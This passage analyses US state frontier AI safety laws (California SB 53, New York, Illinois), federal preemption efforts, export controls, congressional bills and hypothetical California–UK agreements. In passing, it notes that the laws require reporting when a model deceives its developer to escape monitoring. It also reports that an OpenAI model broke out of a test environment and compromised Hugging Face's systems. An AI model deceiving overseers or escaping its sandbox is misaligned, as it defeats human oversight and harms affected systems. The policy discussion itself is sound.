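New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the program's running costs. A developer that doesn't register faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

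Cities have played a large part in the climate coalitions, but they will have almost no role in carrying out AI safety commitments. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### How do audits differ from testing a model?

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but lawmakers removed the requirement. The first version of New York's bill also required outside evaluation, which lawmakers removed after fierce opposition. Large developers in California and New York must now say how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

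Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference among the laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, although the developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

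The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The EU code requires outside experts to evaluate the model itself, but a developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified experts.

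### How SB 53 refers to international standards

SB 53 refers to international standards in two places. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must match a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, but it doesn't have to match an international one. The legislature would have to adopt any change.

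The law does not specify which standards count, and it does not mention the Seoul commitments or the EU code. A developer could comply by explaining that it has adopted very little. But the law also requires each large developer to follow its own framework. If that framework commits the company to a particular international standard, or includes a promise the company first made in Seoul, breaking that commitment can cost it up to $1 million.

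This is the most direct way for a state to carry out an international AI commitment after a federal withdrawal. The duty depends on what the company has published, so it continues whether or not the United States belongs to the body that wrote the standard. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

This mechanism is weak because the company controls the text. If the company deletes the promise and publishes a justification within 30 days, it no longer owes the state that conduct. California can punish it for breaking its current framework, but not for replacing that framework with a weaker one that still covers the required subjects.

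The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason to let companies revise their methods, but a less persuasive one for letting them abandon their most important promises, such as not releasing a model whose risks they cannot control.

### How the laws compare with Seoul and the EU code

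| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, sometimes as a summary | Yes |
| Set thresholds and reduce risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the company's own standards |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, as a last resort | Yes | **Gap:** no separate ban |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours or 15 days |
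| Have outsiders test the model | Consider it and explain their role | Yes, with exceptions | **Gap:** Illinois audits compliance only |
| Cover manipulation and violations of rights | Research on societal risks | Yes | **Gap:** catastrophic risks only |
| Label AI-generated images and sound | Yes | Not in the safety chapter | **Gap:** not in these three laws |

The most important gap is that the state laws do not ban dangerous models. The companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The state laws require them to describe how they review safeguards before deploying a model, but do not require the review to find those safeguards adequate. A state can enforce the Seoul promise only against a company that has included it in its own framework.

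California has partly closed the last gap with a separate law, the AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed in 2024. It requires large providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio their systems create.

The state laws also cover fewer models than the EU's AI Act does. The Act's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and the EU's AI Office can extend them to a smaller model it considers dangerous enough. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds. A smaller model with dangerous abilities could therefore fall outside the state laws, a problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047.

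State rules for reporting incidents are less strict than their deadlines suggest, because they define an incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The EU code, by contrast, requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The states do require a report if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt.

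Sharing information across borders could be difficult too. California and Illinois let the state send incident reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but do not list foreign governments as recipients. New York lets its new office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That term might include a foreign safety institute, though the law does not specify this. The office can also consider adding reporting and publication requirements through regulation, so it could respond to some new international practices without new legislation.

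States did not necessarily pass their AI laws to carry out international commitments, even where the two match. CSIS found that the state and international rules developed together and involved many of the same companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned on frontier AI. In SB 53's findings, the legislature mentions voluntary frameworks only as an industry practice that some developers followed inconsistently.

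### When federal rules can replace state duties

All three laws let a developer meet certain state duties by following federal rules instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same process in each state. State officials first decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and it meets the state duty as long as it does so. Breaking the federal rule also violates state law.

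In California and New York, a company could follow a federal rule in place of the state's only for reporting serious incidents. It would still have to publish its framework and keep to it. New York also requires a copy of each report when the federal agency gets it, which California's SB 53 does not.

The Illinois clause lets a federal rule replace duties under the whole act, so it sets a higher standard. The federal rule would have to match the state's requirements on incident reporting, independent audits and managing catastrophic risk. The act requires officials to designate at least one such rule, but it is hard to see how they could do so now. The federal framework announced in June 2026 is voluntary and gives the government early access to models rather than requiring audits and incident reports. In November Governor JB Pritzker urged the incoming Democratic Congress to pass federal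 AI safety rules, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

These clauses could make a voluntary standard enforceable because federal guidance can qualify under them. For example, NIST could publish incident-reporting guidance as strict as SB 53, and California could accept it. A large developer that chose to follow the guidance but then failed to do so would face state penalties, even though NIST has no power to impose them.

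The clauses also protect the state duties against a later federal retreat. If the federal government repealed a rule that California or New York had accepted, or weakened it below the state's requirements, the state would have to withdraw its acceptance, and the original duty would then apply again. Illinois would have to update its published guidance in the same situation.

Morrison Foerster expects the clauses to make courts less likely to read a future federal AI law as implicitly overriding the state laws, since companies could follow both. The clauses would not help if Congress explicitly overrode the state laws, as the Trump administration wants. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government might be able to weaken some duties through individual contracts.

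None of the three laws accepts foreign rules as equivalent to its own. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet certain safety requirements by agreeing to be bound by EU requirements, but the act Pritzker signed accepts only federal equivalents.

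## Can Washington block state AI safety laws?

Congress can block state AI safety laws by passing a statute that overrides them, but it has not done so. A president acting alone can sue the states, threaten their funding and press Congress for a statute. The Trump administration has tried all three since December 2025.

| Federal tool | Legal force against a state law |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None by itself |
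| Justice Department lawsuit | Blocks the law only if a judge agrees |
| Conditions on federal grants | The law stays valid, but the state may lose money |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | None, as it is a request to Congress |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, proposed July 2026 | None by itself, but it warns companies of possible enforcement |
| Export controls | Bind the developer and leave the state law in place |
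| Act of Congress | Can override the law completely |

### Orders, grants and guidance

In his order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objected that differing state rules burden start-ups and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Like the April 2025 order on state climate policy, this order cannot void a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Winning against frontier safety laws is difficult because Congress has passed no statute on the subject that they could conflict with.

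The order also threatens states' funding. States whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome could lose some of the remaining money from a federal broadband program. Agencies must also consider limiting other grants to states that agree not to enforce such laws. A state might agree even if its law is valid. But Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs legal authority to impose such a condition. The Supreme Court also requires grant conditions to be clear and related to the program's purpose, and a rule on catastrophic AI risk has little to do with rural broadband.

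The same order called for a proposal to override conflicting state laws, which led to the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to carry out the framework through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The framework changes nothing for the states until Congress passes one of these bills.

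The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has argued that existing federal law overrides some state AI rules. Trump's order gave it 90 days to publish a statement on state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs. The FTC released a proposal on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late and, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, just before a holiday weekend.

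Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer a model toward goals its users did not ask for. Complying with a state law would not excuse them. The FTC (2026) argues that a law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

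The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving users by truthfully disclosing what its model is meant to do. This weakens the case for preemption, because a company that can make an adequate disclosure can obey both state and federal law.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposed statement as guidance, not a rule. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, agrees and adds that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the government judge which AI outputs are accurate. The Supreme Court rejected a similar agency claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), when it refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's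 view, stated in the preface to a regulation, that federal drug-labeling rules displaced state lawsuits.

Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would have little effect on the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they do not require models to give particular answers.

### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination was the first comprehensive one in the country. It covered AI systems that help make decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care and housing, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). Developers had to disclose information about these systems and reduce the risk of discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 despite his reservations, and lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

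Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It had never intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI bias law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department asked the court to declare the law invalid and block it, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

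In May 2026, before any judge had ruled on those claims, Colorado's legislature replaced the law.

The lawsuits may have hurried Colorado's legislature, but it might well have changed the AI law that spring without them. Employers had worried about the law since 2024, and efforts to amend it were already under way when the Justice Department intervened, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) reported. Lawmakers also had to act before June 30 if they wanted to spare companies the original requirements.

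Replacing Colorado's law also helped the administration less than a court victory would have, because without a ruling, another state can still copy the 2024 version. The replacement did not end the dispute, since the FTC's July proposal still listed Colorado's revised act as an example of a law that might lead companies to steer their models.

Federal pressure did not stop New York or Illinois from completing their frontier laws after Trump's order. Colorado's law may have fared differently because it affected employers and other businesses across the state, which gave many of them a reason to lobby against it. The frontier laws cover only a few very large developers.

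The equal-protection argument against Colorado would not work against the frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination, but a free-speech argument might. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing partly that this compels speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had accepted a similar argument against another California law, finding that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

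California's frontier law, SB 53, also requires companies to publish reports. The state could argue that a safety framework describes a company's own precautions, which is closer to an ordinary product disclosure than to an opinion on hate speech. But a developer that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated could object to having to discuss them publicly.

### Do these laws burden interstate commerce?

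In his order, Trump accuses some states of interfering with interstate commerce. Courts limit the burdens states can place on interstate commerce, much as they do for foreign commerce. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a rule in California can affect what the developer does in Texas.

The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in cramped enclosures or from their offspring. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The pork producers conceded that the law treated California farmers the same way, but argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business in other states.

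All nine justices rejected that argument. Many ordinary state laws affect businesses in other states, and the Court's main concern has been discrimination in favor of local companies. The producers also argued that the law's burden on trade clearly outweighed its local benefits, but they lost that claim five to four. The majority did not agree on a reason. Some thought judges could not weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six justices would still let courts compare burdens and benefits in at least some cases.

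*Ross* therefore helps states defend their AI laws but doesn't make those laws immune from challenge. California, New York and Illinois each apply the same rules to developers headquartered in or out of the state. Many of the companies covered are Californian, so it would be hard to argue that California is shifting the whole cost onto outsiders. Companies this large can also easily afford to write and publish a safety framework, and they can comply with different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

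A challenge would be more promising if two states imposed duties that a company could not meet at the same time, such as one requiring it to publish test results that the other required it to keep secret. Rules on internal use may also be open to challenge, because *Ross* left room to contest state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, it could argue that Illinois had no authority to require a risk assessment. Illinois could much more easily regulate a model that the company sold to people there.

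*Ross* limits only what judges can do when Congress has passed no law. Congress can use its power over commerce to override all three state laws, even if none of them burdens trade enough for a court to strike it down.

### What export controls can do

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could restrict an AI model without a new law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these steps as a licensing system in practice, although the June order underlying the voluntary early-access framework disclaims creating one.

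Export controls have more force than the other executive tools because they rest on an act of Congress. A state cannot order a company to release a model that the federal government has lawfully restricted, but the restriction does not excuse the company from publishing its safety framework or reporting incidents. California's law also reduces the potential for conflict by letting companies redact published documents to protect national security.

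Export controls could do more damage to international cooperation. They can cover technical information as well as products, so a company might need a federal license to send a foreign government details of a dangerous capability. A state law that required the company to share those details could then conflict directly with federal law.

The June action also changes the argument over who should regulate frontier AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. Its position shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The administration can now argue more plausibly that frontier AI is a national security matter for the federal government, but it will find it harder to argue that states' concerns are unfounded.

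A court would still need to identify a specific federal rule or policy that the state laws obstruct. A state that requires a developer to prepare for dangerous capabilities seems to help federal security officials more than it hinders them.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered broader limits on state AI laws than anything the president can impose alone.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
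|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | Would have lasted ten years |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No new state duties in three areas |
| September 2026 | Draft Senate bill | Would override state AI laws |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft | Would override some state laws |
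| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Floor preemption, leaving stronger state laws in force |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the 2025 moratorium from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. State lawmakers, attorneys general and some Republicans had opposed it. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

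Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attempted such a compromise in June 2026. Their draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate models once they are in use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

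They narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas:

- **Transparency about catastrophic risk:** what a developer must disclose about its safety practices, its tests and its models' capabilities.
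- **Outside review:** audits, evaluations and certification by anyone other than the developer, including requirements to register or to give outsiders access to a model.
- **Incident reporting:** what a developer must report to any government body about stolen models, loss of control and similar events.

The word "new" could mean duties that states adopt later or any duties beyond the federal ones. But the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Unlike the June draft's three-year ban, the restriction has no end date.

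*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also stop a state from carrying out some international commitments. In the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the ban on state reporting rules covers reports to any "governmental entity," with no exception for foreign ones, so California probably could not require a developer to report an accident to Britain's AI safety institute.

States would still control their own purchases of AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. They might also be able to write into law the promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit not to release a model whose risks they cannot control. Such a law does not clearly fall within any of the three areas the bill preempts, but a developer would argue that it conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and might win.

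In return, the bill would impose federal duties stricter than the states' in several respects. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate, which no state requires. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue over violations, but a federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

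The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. An action like the one against Anthropic in June would have to follow this procedure if imminent catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason.

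The main danger for states is that a future administration could neglect the federal system, either by raising the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers or by enforcing the rules weakly. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but state legislatures could not restore the duties that companies no longer had. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

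Other proposals offered new federal safety powers in exchange for limits on states. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, because evaluators would need no license and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Anthropic admitted that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

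Trahan has since moved toward the states' position. On November 19, 2026, she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would use floor preemption, so states could add to the federal requirements but not fall below them. If the federal deadline for reporting a serious incident were 72 hours, as in the July bill, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, but a state with a deadline shorter than 72 hours could keep its own.

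Floor preemption would let states add new international commitments to their laws even after a federal law existed. It would be harder to apply where the state and federal rules differ in kind. For example, a state might require reports on more types of incident but allow more time to file them, and a court would have to decide whether the state's rule was stronger or weaker than the federal one.

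### What the next Congress might do

The July bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes their plans to require independent testing of advanced models and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has made mandatory independent evaluation part of his campaign.

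The midterm results make a bill that simply blocks state safety laws much less likely. Even a Republican majority would have had difficulty finding the 60 Senate votes to pass one. But Democrats will also struggle to pass strict federal rules. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

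Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate." A serious AI accident could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, and supporters of preemption could seek limits on state laws in those bills in exchange. Without such an accident or deal, Congress will most likely pass neither federal AI rules nor limits on state laws in 2027, leaving the California, New York and Illinois laws in place.

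## Would a California agreement on AI safety with a foreign government survive, and would it work?

California does not appear to have signed an agreement with another government to test AI models or report accidents. Its closest agreements cover AI as one subject among many. A memorandum with Denmark covers climate, technology and "digital and cyber resilience", according to the Governor of California's *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts* (2025). The February 2026 memorandum with the United Kingdom mentions AI mainly as a topic for research.

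In the three hypothetical agreements below, California and the United Kingdom promise progressively more. Each agreement has to survive the functional test for compacts, foreign-affairs preemption, export controls and any federal AI law.

### Version 1: exchanging incident reports and testing methods

Suppose California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the state's AI safety law, SB 53, agrees to exchange reports of serious incidents and testing methods with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. They copy the legal terms of the February memorandum, so the agreement is voluntary and either side can leave at any time.

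California and the UK might not need a new document to cooperate on AI safety. Their existing memorandum allows policy discussions about regulation, research with universities and any other cooperation both sides accept, and they can amend it in writing. But its contact points are the British energy department and California's environmental agency, so the governments would at least have to name offices with some knowledge of AI.

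This exchange would almost certainly pass the functional test, because it sets up no joint body and leaves federal power untouched. The word "exchange" sounds like a bargain, so the text should let each side decide what to send regardless of what it receives. Foreign-affairs preemption is unlikely, because no federal policy forbids such contacts and the federal government shares testing practices with Britain through the international network of AI institutes.

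The most likely obstacle is California's own law, SB 53, which does not include foreign governments among those who may receive incident reports from the state. A governor cannot change that by signing a memorandum, so until the legislature amends the law, California could offer Britain little more than public documents and the anonymized summary of incidents that its emergency office must prepare each year from 2027.

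Export controls could limit the exchange of testing methods. They generally don't cover published information, but some of the best tests are secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. A test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent may also contain dangerous technical details, so California might need a federal license to send it to London. Advice on how to design or score a test would raise fewer problems.

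Congress could also leave California with no incident reports to share with a foreign government. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would stop the state from requiring new ones, though the revised bill would let stricter state rules stand.

### Version 2: accepting each other's audits

If California required outside audits of frontier developers but accepted those done under British rules, and Britain did the same for Californian audits, a company could satisfy both governments with one audit. This would resemble the link between California's and Quebec's carbon markets, with audits in place of emissions permits.

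California does not require these audits yet, but it has begun to prepare for them. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory outside testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

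The recommendations leave some important choices to the legislature, including who selects and pays the outside organizations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, noted this gap in comments collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Britain could hardly rely on Californian audits until lawmakers fill this gap, because an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Britain would also need its own audit requirement. The European Union might be a better first partner, because its AI Act already places binding safety duties on developers.

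Accepting each other's audits is riskier under the Compact Clause than sharing information, because each side's acceptance might depend on the other's. California could reduce the risk by doing what it did with Quebec. It would first change its own rules to accept any foreign audit at least as strict as its own, whether or not the other country accepted California's audits. It would sign a statement about coordinating with Britain only after making that change.

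Whether a court would find the law preempted on foreign-affairs grounds would depend partly on how the legislature explained it. Checking auditors' qualifications looks like ordinary state licensing of professionals. But the judge in the Quebec case thought California had gone beyond its traditional role by building a carbon market to encourage other countries to act. A law on audits would be safer if it aimed to protect Californians and spare companies duplicate work. It would also be safer if it accepted auditors from any country that meets the standard, because favoring British auditors over French or Japanese ones would invite a claim under the foreign commerce rules.

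Auditors may need to see technical details that a company does not publish. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company might need a license even if British auditors read the files in San Francisco. American auditors could do the work and send Britain only their conclusions, but the British government would have to trust them.

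This arrangement would most likely fail in Congress. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state audit requirements, so California would have no audit of its own that a British one could replace. Under the revised bill, California could keep a stricter audit, but a developer would still have to undergo the federal one, whatever Britain accepted. That would remove much of the saving that makes the arrangement attractive to companies.

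### Version 3: limiting training runs and admitting inspectors

In the most ambitious agreement, California and Britain bind themselves to forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power. They let a joint team inspect data centers, and neither can leave without a year's notice.

California might eventually adopt its own limit on AI. The November recommendations would let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A proposed ballot measure went further. Its *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* describes a state commission that could delay some expansions of AI capability and fine companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue for certain violations. A state that adopted such rules alone would face lawsuits, but not under the Compact Clause, because it would have made no promise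 to another government.

The binding agreement with Britain has every sign of a compact, since each side's duties depend on the other's, a joint body has real power, and neither side can leave at will. It would also interfere with federal power, because California would already have made a different promise if a president wanted to negotiate a worldwide limit or speed up American development. It would therefore need Congress's consent. A judge might treat it as a treaty, which states cannot make even with Congress's consent, because it looks more like arms control than a shared carbon market.

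Foreign-affairs preemption is also a serious danger. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and stressed competition with China (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, Associated Press). At the end of September 2026 he also signed a voluntary safety accord with technology executives. Courts have required a definite foreign policy for preemption, and neither a speech nor an accord with companies qualifies. But a president could create such a policy, for instance through an agreement with another country. The administration could also argue that California was holding back American companies while Chinese ones continued, which would be far more concrete evidence of harm than it offered against the Quebec link.

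Federal AI law and export controls would add to the difficulty. A June 2026 House draft covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and a law like it would block California's limit. Foreign government inspectors would probably need to examine chips, software or unreleased models whose export the Commerce Department can control. California also could not easily forbid a company from training a model in Texas if the company never offered it to Californians.

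The governments could replace the agreement with separate laws that set the same limit. That would be much safer under the Compact Clause, as the 1985 case on New England banking laws suggests. But either government could then repeal its limit without warning, and neither could inspect the other's data centers. Losing inspections would be serious, because a company or government that secretly broke the limit could gain an advantage over those that kept it. However, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the federal government to speed up work on technology for verifying AI commitments, which suggests that a reliable inspection system is not ready even if the governments kept the agreement.

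| | Exchange information | Accept audits | Limit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact test | Passes | Probably passes if each side acts on its own | Fails without consent, and may be a forbidden treaty |
| Foreign-affairs preemption | Unlikely | Possible, depending on the law's purpose | Likely if the president adopts a definite policy |
| Federal AI law | Could end state incident reports | Could end state audits | Could bar limits on development |
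| Export controls | Affect unpublished tests | Affect foreign auditors | Affect foreign inspectors |
| Most likely point of failure | SB 53's list of recipients | A new federal law | The Compact Clause |

### Can a partial coalition make AI safer?

An emissions cut in California helps even if Texas does nothing, because the atmosphere does not distinguish between their carbon dioxide.

Some AI risks work in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. An agreement that eliminates the risk from four of the developers lowers that chance to 2 percent. Covering most developers can therefore be very useful when the danger comes from each company's own accidents.

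Other risks depend on whether anyone builds or releases a certain kind of model. If a model could teach amateurs to make a deadly virus, four companies would achieve little by withholding theirs once a fifth released one. The fifth company may even develop such a model sooner if customers, investors and researchers leave the other four, which would be the AI equivalent of leakage. Holding back would not prevent the danger, but it could delay it and give governments time to prepare vaccines or other defenses.

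A training limit in California and Britain would suffer badly from this problem because it would not cover Chinese developers, or perhaps American ones that train models in other states. If it held in California, it could also shift the lead to companies that take fewer precautions.

Incident reporting can work without every company taking part. According to *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers can use a report like that to look for the same weakness in their own tests. The main danger is that officials assume a company is safe because it hasn't reported any incidents.

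Transparency also works in part. When a developer publishes its safety framework to comply with California law, British officials can read it without an agreement, so the benefit of an exchange would come from sharing confidential reports and testing methods. California would probably gain more from the testing methods than Britain would, since Britain already has an institute that specializes in testing.

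Outside audits can make each participating company more careful, whatever its competitors do. Accepting a foreign audit saves money but doesn't by itself make anyone safer. It could reduce safety if both governments came to depend on the same careless auditor.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Reports from companies can help them choose, and other governments will want to hear about models that cause serious harm within their borders. This is a sensible reason to share information, but the evidence reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it. SB 53's main duties began in January 2026, so it is too early to know whether governments or companies will do so.

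A lawful agreement would therefore probably reduce risk a little by helping officials and developers learn from failures sooner, but it could not stop developers elsewhere from building a dangerous model.

### What gives California leverage?

California's share of frontier AI is much larger than its share of emissions. Newsom's office says the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it "the epicenter of global AI innovation". A ranking of 50 companies is weak evidence of who builds the most capable models, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's models, is based in London. An agreement between California and Britain could therefore cover a large part of the industry outside China, whereas U.S. Climate Alliance members produce only about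 40 percent of American emissions.

The state's market matters as much as its companies. California has the world's fourth-largest economy, according to the governor's office, and few developers would stop selling there to avoid writing a safety report. Kohler calls the state's record of setting national and global standards the "California Effect". California's AI law needs no federal waiver, unlike its car standards, which depended on waivers that Congress could revoke.

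Large developers would also rather follow one set of rules than fifty. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Until Congress acts, a company may find it simplest to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere. But the same preference gives it a reason to ask Congress to override the states.

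Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's November recommendations or treat them as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York and Illinois have already passed laws that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired. If Congress also copied California, the state would have influenced national policy without a foreign partner.

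### What limits it?

A company that left California would still have to follow rules that apply to anyone selling a model to Californians. Moving would be more effective for avoiding limits on training or internal use, because a developer can do that work in another state.

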